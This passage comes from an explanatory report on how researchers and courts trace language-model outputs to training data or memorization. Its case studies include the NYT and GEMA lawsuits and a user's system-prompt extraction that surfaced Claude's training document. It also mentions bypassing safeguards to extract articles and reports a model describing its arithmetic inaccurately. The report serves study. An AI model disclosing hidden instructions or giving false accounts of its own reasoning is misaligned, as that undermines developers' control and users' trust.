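H describes how quickly predictions on the rest of the training data would get worse as the weights change. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so every practical method approximates it.

Researchers test such methods on facts whose sources they know. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced a test that includes adding new facts to a model, so that researchers know in advance which documents the facts came from. *TRAK* (2023), which presents another attribution method, applied the test to Google's mT5 model. The method ranks the training texts for each fact and scores higher the closer to the top it places a text that states the fact.

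*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) extended this to an 8-billion-weight model and its pretraining data. Its method, TrackStar, was better than earlier gradient methods at finding both texts that state a fact and texts that affect the model's prediction. But BM25, an ordinary search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and doesn't use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact.

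The two kinds of result differ partly because the gradient methods are imperfect and partly because a text can affect an answer without containing it. In the Holmen case, the texts that did most to make "21 years" probable may well have been ordinary Norwegian crime reports that didn't mention him. A list of influential documents could therefore be correct and still include no source for the answer. The study found, though, that the two kinds of result agreed more closely as models improved.

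Of these methods, only influence functions aim directly at the cause of a single output. They do not test memorization, and they require both the weights and the training data, so outsiders cannot use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. As with counterfactual memorization, each copy of a widely repeated passage gets a low score.

### Copying from the context and recalling from the weights

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that transforms the information at each position.

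*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic, describes attention heads that copy text from earlier in the context. Suppose a conversation contains the name "Hjalmar Holmen", and "Hjalmar" comes up again later. One head has already marked "Holmen" as the token that followed "Hjalmar". A head in a later layer, the induction head, finds that mark and makes "Holmen" more probable as the next token. This works equally well for random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model remembering the text from training.

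Recall of facts involves other parts of the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and others gave GPT-2 XL unfinished sentences, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the name until the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activity at one position and layer at a time. Restoring middle layers at the last token of the name helped most to recover the answer. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Niklas Stoehr and others reported that memorization of whole passages in a small GPT-Neo model was spread over many components, though the lower layers and one attention head that focused on rare words stood out.

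These experiments test the cause of an output by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for example by naming the wrong capital for a country. Some attention heads pushed the model toward the answer in the prompt and others toward the memorized one. Adjusting a single head could make a model give the answer from the prompt in up to 88% of cases.

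That design works only when the two sources disagree. But when someone wants to know whether a chatbot recited a document or read it from a fetched page, both sources contain the same words. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model with and without a document in its context and measured how its internal activity changed. A classifier used that change to predict whether the document had been in the training data, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.95. Scores based on token probabilities reached at most 0.60.

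Those figures come from WikiMIA, so the classifier may have learned to tell old articles from new ones. The researchers checked that similarity of topic did not explain the result, but that check did not remove the difference in dates. On the Wikipedia texts collected by Duan and colleagues, where both groups are the same age, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in origin between the groups. A more likely explanation is that the labels did not separate articles these models had trained on from articles they had not. The labels record whether an article was in the Pile's training set or its test set, and a company that trained on Wikipedia would probably have used articles from both. Neither result therefore shows whether the method detects membership. The researchers also say that the method cannot establish which source a model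 used for an individual answer.

Recall and reasoning can also overlap. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems, some with deliberately wrong answers, until the models had memorized the wrong answers almost perfectly. The hidden layers still contained traces of the right ones. On one task, a simple classifier could read the correct intermediate result from the fifth layer for over 30% of the problems with memorized wrong answers, compared with 5% by guessing. The models seemed to begin the calculation as usual, then replace its result with the memorized answer in later layers. An answer can therefore come from memory even when the model's hidden layers show signs of reasoning.

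### Probes for memorized text

A probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To build one for memorization, researchers record the model's activity on passages it has memorized and passages it hasn't, then train the probe to tell the two apart. The best probes in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.811 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.929 for Llama-3.2-1B.

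A probe, like a membership score, can succeed for the wrong reason. Memorized passages are often licences, famous quotations or lists, and a probe might recognize the type of text instead of memorization. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measured this with a control that estimates how well a probe can tell sets of passages apart when they don't differ in memorization. The control's accuracy was about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B, compared with 0.5 for chance. Without the control, a study would have counted all of that as memorization. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.30 for Mistral-7B and 0.35 for Pythia-70M, so they do seem to detect something related to memorization. One of the checks used only 30 passages whose membership the study had verified.

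Probes of this kind test for memorization but don't show what caused an output. Barez and colleagues warn more generally against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network, since a model may not use everything a probe can find. Training a probe also requires examples that another method has already classified correctly, and investigators lack these for a closed chatbot.

### Familiar names

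Models also carry a signal for whether they recognize a name. Javier Ferrando and others found it in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They broke the models' activity down into features, patterns that tend to respond to one kind of thing. Some features were active for well-known athletes, films, cities and songs, and others for names the model did not know. Artificially activating the features for unknown names made a chat model decline to answer questions about people it knew. Activating the features for known names made it invent facts about people who did not exist.

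Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features associated with declining to answer are active by default, and recognizing a name suppresses them. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it replied that it could not find a record of him. When the researchers activated the features for a known name, the model assigned Batkin a sport.

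This signal indicates that a name is familiar, but it does not detect recall. A model can recognize a name while knowing very little about the person. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and then credited him with a well-known paper he did not write. The signal may therefore be active even when the model is making something up, and it does not identify a document or a memorized passage.

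Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest model in these studies to a deployed chatbot, and only its developer could trace its internal activity. The researchers traced selected examples and reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not measure how often it could distinguish recalled answers from invented ones. The result for GPT-3, the other commercial model, depended on comparing old books with new ones. None of the studies shows that a score, a probe or a map of internal activity can reliably identify recalled text in a deployed chatbot.

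### Asking the chatbot

Many users ask the chatbot where an answer came from, but a model has no list of the documents it trained on. A correct reply can come from what the model learned from press reports about its training data, or from a description the developer may have put in the hidden instructions, without any recollection of training.

For *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers with references and checked whether the cited works existed. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. These models are old, and current chatbots can search the web. The study also tested only whether a source existed, not whether it was in the training data.

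*DE-COP* (2024), by André Duarte and others, tests membership more directly with a quiz. It shows a model a passage from a book alongside paraphrases and asks which is the exact text. A model trained on the book should choose correctly more often. Because the model only has to pick a text, the test does not depend on it accurately reporting what it was trained on. But the books in the test again included old ones as members and new ones as non-members, and Das and colleagues expected the set to have the same flaws as the one it extended.

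In one example from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's explanation of its answer did not match how it had computed the answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

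Models' statements about their training are sometimes right. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of risky choices that never described the choices as risky. The model then described its attitude to risk as bold. This was a general tendency acquired in training, which is much easier to report than the document behind a particular sentence.

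## Case reports and court evidence

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on thousands of passages. Outside the laboratory, someone usually has to decide whether to believe a single surprising answer. In November 2025, for example, a user got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to print what seemed to be the document the company had used to shape the model's character.

### The document Claude printed

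On the day Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Opus, Richard Weiss tried to extract its system message, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. Several answers included a section called "soul_overview". In his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), Weiss first thought the model had made the section up, because Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to invent sections at the beginning of their system messages. But the text seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the answer ten times, and the only difference he saw was a missing parenthetical remark.

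Weiss then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens and described it on the forum LessWrong. It appeared to be text that Anthropic had trained the model on, not part of the system message. Its length supports this. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a later Anthropic document of just over 35,000 tokens is more than ten times as long as the published system message for Opus 4.5. That message therefore has at most about 3,500 tokens, too few to contain what Weiss found. Length alone can't rule out further hidden text that Anthropic had not published.

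### What ten matching answers are worth

Repeating a prompt is a useful test only if the answers could have differed. Most developer interfaces have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token more strongly, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

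Suppose a chatbot is inventing a page of text. At 25 places it chooses between two wordings, one with a probability of 60% and the other 40%. The rest of the page is certain. Two runs agree at one of these places if both choose the more likely wording or both choose the other, so at a temperature of 1 they agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. To produce the same page, they have to agree at all 25 places.

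| Temperature | Probability of the preferred wording | Chance that two runs produce the same page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | about 1 in 13 million |
| 0.5 | 69% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Weiss's ten matching answers are strong evidence against the model making up the text as it went along only if his settings allowed the answers to differ. At a temperature of 1, ten matching pages would practically rule that out. At zero, they would be almost no evidence, because the model would be expected to repeat its answer even if it had made the text up. The missing remark shows that something varied, but not that the temperature was above zero. Commercial systems can give slightly different answers even at zero, because small rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen.

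Regenerating an answer also leaves the earlier conversation in place, so ten new conversations with the same short prompt are a better test.

Even with a high temperature and new conversations, a short invention can repeat. If a model gives a made-up version number a probability of 95%, the number will appear in all ten of its runs about 60% of the time. A long invented passage of ordinary prose is less likely to repeat because its wording could change in many places. If a 500-token answer comes out the same in three of every four attempts, its tokens have an average probability of about 99.94%. Invented text rarely reaches that level unless it is a list or a fixed template.

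An investigator can also run the same prompt several times and keep the wording that most runs agree on. This removes occasional mistakes. If five runs each have a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the majority will make it less than 1% of the time. But if the chance is 60%, the majority will make it 68% of the time. Voting finds the wording the model produces most often, which may not be the original wording. If the investigator then pastes the agreed text into the prompt to get the next part, every later run starts with the same mistakes, and their agreement is no longer independent evidence for the document as a whole.

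Repetition also doesn't show who wrote a text. A model that had memorized an outsider's essay about how Anthropic should train Claude would reproduce it just as consistently, so someone had to ask Anthropic whether the document was its own.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Willison had seen the text but did not report on it until 2 December 2025, when Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was based on a real document. She said that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. Anthropic had not yet released the document, but it had little to gain from claiming an invented one. Her statement established that the document existed and was in the training data. Together with the close match between the document and the output, it also showed that the model had memorized much of the text.

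Askell cautioned that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document". Her statement is therefore better evidence for the text as a whole than for any single sentence quoted from it as Anthropic's policy. If 99% of the 14,000 tokens were right, 140 would still be wrong, and one wrong token can reverse the meaning of a rule.

Askell said that people at Anthropic had come to call the text the "soul doc", which Claude "clearly picked up on", but that the company would not use this name for it. The model may therefore have learned the name from somewhere other than the document. The section's odd title was a real nickname, though a reader could easily have taken it as a sign that the model had made the text up.

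In January 2026 Anthropic published a version of the document, now called a constitution, that is over 35,000 tokens long. Weiss's extraction can be partly checked against it. The extraction came first, so if a long, distinctive passage appears in both, the model can't have copied it from the published version. If a passage appears only in the extraction, the model may have invented it, or Anthropic may have removed or rewritten it, since Askell had said in December that the company was still revising the text. The published version's extra 21,000 tokens don't show how much the extraction missed, because Anthropic may have written many of them later.

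A complete check would compare the extracted text with the version Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5. Only Anthropic can do this unless it releases that version. Repeating the experiment on newer models would not help much, because their training data may include the published constitution, Weiss's post and the articles about it.

### A notebook from nowhere

In the Claude case, the company that knew the answer gave it, but researchers at hCaptcha, which makes tests for keeping bots off websites, got no such answer. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes how they tested the developer interface for Google's Gemini and deliberately caused an error. None of their prompts involved programming, but Gemini returned a long notebook, a document that mixes computer code with its results. The notebook looked like something another customer had sent, and it included a folder path containing a person's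 first name.

The researchers considered three explanations: Gemini had invented the notebook, had memorized it, or had sent them another user's data.

The contents point toward invention. The code loads a tool from a module that doesn't exist, which would stop a real program. It makes predictions with a model after training that model had apparently failed. It reports the size of a table with 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns, which would need about 47 gigabytes of memory, but runs out of memory only at a later step. It also removes common words such as "of" and "the" from a set of film reviews, yet the reviews it prints afterwards still contain them. Real notebooks can have contradictions like these too because, as hCaptcha notes, people edit the code after running it or paste together results from several runs.

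To check for memorization, the researchers searched the web for the distinctive parts and found no identical text. This is weak evidence against memorization, since even a nine-terabyte collection missed more than half of the ChatGPT outputs that Nasr and colleagues found by hand. The notebook's reviews do match public text, a collection of 50,000 IMDb reviews that many programming courses use. But these matches don't favor any of the three explanations. A customer could have loaded the collection, and Gemini could have learned its first few rows from the many published notebooks that print them, whether or not it had memorized this one.

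The researchers also argued that an invented text would have been more closely related to their prompts. That argument is doubtful, because a model in an abnormal state can produce text unrelated to its input, as ChatGPT did when Nasr and colleagues extracted passages from it.

A leak was plausible. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) report that in September 2025 the company found a fault that had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong customers. The fault affected certain third-party models offered through the same service, but not Gemini. Google could confirm that leak because it operates the system.

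Google could not reproduce hCaptcha's result and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination. Failure to reproduce a leak proves little, because the result would depend on what another customer was sending at that moment. A search of Google's records would be much better evidence. hCaptcha says that companies probably store their users' prompts or hashes of them, which are short codes computed from a text, and that it should be easy to check whether anyone had sent such a long and unusual prompt, but it does not report the result of such a check. Judging from the contents alone, the model seems most likely to have invented the text from familiar material, but this has not been confirmed.

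### A stranger's phone number

Short private details are even harder to trace. In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the UK, asked the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp how to contact the train company TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the private number of a property industry executive, according to the Ars Technica article *To avoid admitting ignorance*.

The headlines suggest different causes. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, implies that the assistant had the number and disclosed it. The Ars Technica headline implies that the assistant presented a guess as fact.

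The number was real, but that is weak evidence that the chatbot had memorized it. British mobile numbers have nine digits after the initial "07", which allows about a billion combinations, and people use around a hundred million of them. A made-up number therefore has roughly a one in ten chance of belonging to somebody. The bitcoin address that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT was much stronger evidence of memorization.

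The assistant also wrongly presented the number as a train company's helpline. If it had recalled a fact about the executive, it would have connected the number with his name or business, so at most it could have recalled the digits. If a user had asked for the executive by name and received the correct number, a lucky guess would have been very unlikely.

Three checks could help explain how the assistant came to give a stranger the executive's number. If the number was on a web page before the model's training cutoff, the model could have memorized it. If most of the digits matched the company's real helpline, the assistant had probably started with the right number and gone wrong partway through. Meta's records could show whether the assistant had any access to WhatsApp users' numbers, and the incident would be a leak of account data only if the number came from there.

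### A hundred newspaper articles

Courts can make companies hand over records that outside investigators never see. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Exhibit J of its complaint presented 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles (The New York Times, 2023). For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and printed the model's continuation beside the original.

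The exhibit describes the prompts as short snippets from the beginning of an article. The first five vary a great deal:

| Subject of the article | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The facial recognition company Clearview AI | 7 |
| Russian bounties for killing soldiers in Afghanistan | 21 |
| "Murder hornets" in the United States | about 215 |
| Apple's factories abroad | about 240 |
| Loans to New York taxi drivers | about 310 |

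GPT-4's continuation of the 21-word prompt is harder to explain as prediction than its continuation of the 310-word prompt, because the model had so little text to work from. It continued the report about the bounties with about 150 words identical to the original, then left out the word "that" and carried on correctly to the end of the excerpt. The identical run is about four times the usual 50-token minimum. The passage includes the number of Americans killed in combat in 2019 and a meeting in late March, neither of which is in the prompt.

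In the hornet example, GPT-4 switched from recall to invention mid-sentence. It followed the article closely up to "On a cold morning in early December". The original continues with a man stepping onto his porch and finding a dead hornet, but GPT-4 wrote that two dozen scientists met in an office building in Olympia, the state capital. The style doesn't change, so a reader without the original would have no reason to trust one half of the sentence more than the other.

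*OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) reports that in January 2024 OpenAI called such output a "rare bug" and accused the newspaper of not telling the full story. OpenAI did not mainly deny that the matches were real. Its head of intellectual property, Tom Rubin, said that the prompts did not represent normal use and that many of the examples no longer worked, according to The Decoder. The fact that many no longer worked is weak evidence about the original model, because Rubin also said that OpenAI was constantly making its products more resistant to such prompts.

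In a motion the following month, OpenAI alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, excerpts from the articles, a bug and deceptive prompts, BTW Media reported. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). The exhibit supports the Times for some articles, but it also includes a 310-word prompt, which is longer than a few sentences.

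The number of attempts still matters to both sides. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. A complete record would show how often the method failed, and so how easily a user could get the chatbot to reproduce an article. It would do little to weaken the best examples, because even 100,000 attempts would not produce 150 matching words of news by chance.

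Later, *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) also reported extracting some of the exhibit's articles from the models after bypassing their safeguards.

### Rare in conversations

By September 2026 the argument had moved from whether GPT-4 could reproduce articles to how often ChatGPT does so for real users. OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) sets out the company's figures:

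| Test | Result according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of verbatim reproduction |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles, with over 68,000 outputs | no cases |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force reproduction of 19 articles with over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts tried to force it with over 250 million prompts | part of the text of less than 2.6% of the works, and under 4.4% of each on average |

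The 24 cases are 0.00012% of the conversations, or about 1,200 per billion. OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest rate would equal less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have used a larger set or counted differently. According to the brief, the longest passages the publishers' experts identified were 29 and 43 words. Only the 43-word passage would pass a 50-token test, since 50 tokens is about 37 words.

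These figures show that users seldom get copied articles, but they don't measure how much the models have memorized. Few people open a chat with the first sentence of an old newspaper report. OpenAI says in its brief that people don't use ChatGPT to reproduce old articles and that it trains its models to refuse such requests. A memorized article doesn't appear in the logs if nobody asks for it or if a filter removes it.

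The percentages from the forced tests are small, but the totals could still be large. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If 2.6% of those were partly extractable, that would be about 280,000 works, though OpenAI gives the 2.6% only as an upper limit and only for some of the publishers.

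The sample of 20 million conversations is in dispute. In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them. They also alleged that OpenAI had replaced millions of the logs they requested and removed so much from the rest that the sample was unusable. They asked the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on it. A better sample may exist, because in March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

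Some of the matches may come from web browsing rather than memory. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI argued that the publishers confuse model training with ChatGPT's web browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). To count cases of recall, an expert would have to separate conversations that used browsing from those that didn't.

The most direct evidence would be a search of OpenAI's training data. OpenAI says in its brief that the web pages it used included news articles, but it calls its use of the publishers' particular works "alleged". In September 2024 its lawyers told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. The publishers then had to inspect the data in a controlled room in San Francisco. According to their motion, an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that the company could search its training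 data and logs, and had already searched them for the publishers' content. If so, OpenAI could determine which articles were in the training data without relying on the model's outputs.

As of 2 November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein in New York had not ruled on the motions, Rijo reported. A ruling may leave much of the dispute about what GPT-4 memorized undecided, because the main legal question is whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Either side could win, whether the court finds that GPT-4 memorized articles or that it rarely repeats them.

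### Song lyrics in Munich

The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 had to decide whether ChatGPT had memorized song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The songs included "Atemlos", "Männer" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The prompts were simple. Förster (2026), a law professor, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that it is an expert on lyrics and asks for the words of a song by title. The answers were identical or nearly identical to the originals.

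The lyrics were in the training data, so the court did not have to infer this from ChatGPT's output. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and found that they matched. According to PwC's summary of the judgment, the court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. The law firm Härting says that the court considered both the amount of matching text and its wording, and did not require a perfect copy.

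An editor's headnote to the official text of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) states the general rule that a court can find that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The simplicity matters because a prompt that names a song supplies almost none of its lyrics, whereas some prompts in the Times exhibit contained several paragraphs of the article.

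This reasoning is sound for long passages, although it has no measured error rate. German judges decide such questions by whether the evidence convinces them, not by a statistical threshold. Cooper and colleagues would have asked for a negative control, such as requests for the lyrics of songs released after the model's training cutoff. This control would take little effort, and the model would almost certainly fail to reproduce whole songs.

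Coincidence would matter more for a short excerpt, because rhyme limits the choice of words at the end of a line and some song lyrics consist largely of stock phrases. Once a chatbot has produced a chorus, it can copy the later repetitions from its own answer, so only the first chorus counts as evidence of memory.

GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had altered some lyrics and attributed them to the songwriters, but the court dismissed that claim. A few changed lines don't weaken the evidence for memorization if the rest of a song matches, just as the missing "that" doesn't weaken the Times's example.

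The Regional Court Munich I concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that people could reproduce, even though the models store them as probability values and not as an ordinary copy (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). It treated both the memorized lyrics in the model and their appearance in an answer as reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

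OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the music site laut.de in *KI-Urteil* (2026). German appeal courts normally accept the first court's findings of fact unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. The appeal may therefore change whether a memorized song legally counts as a copy without changing the finding that the models had memorized it.
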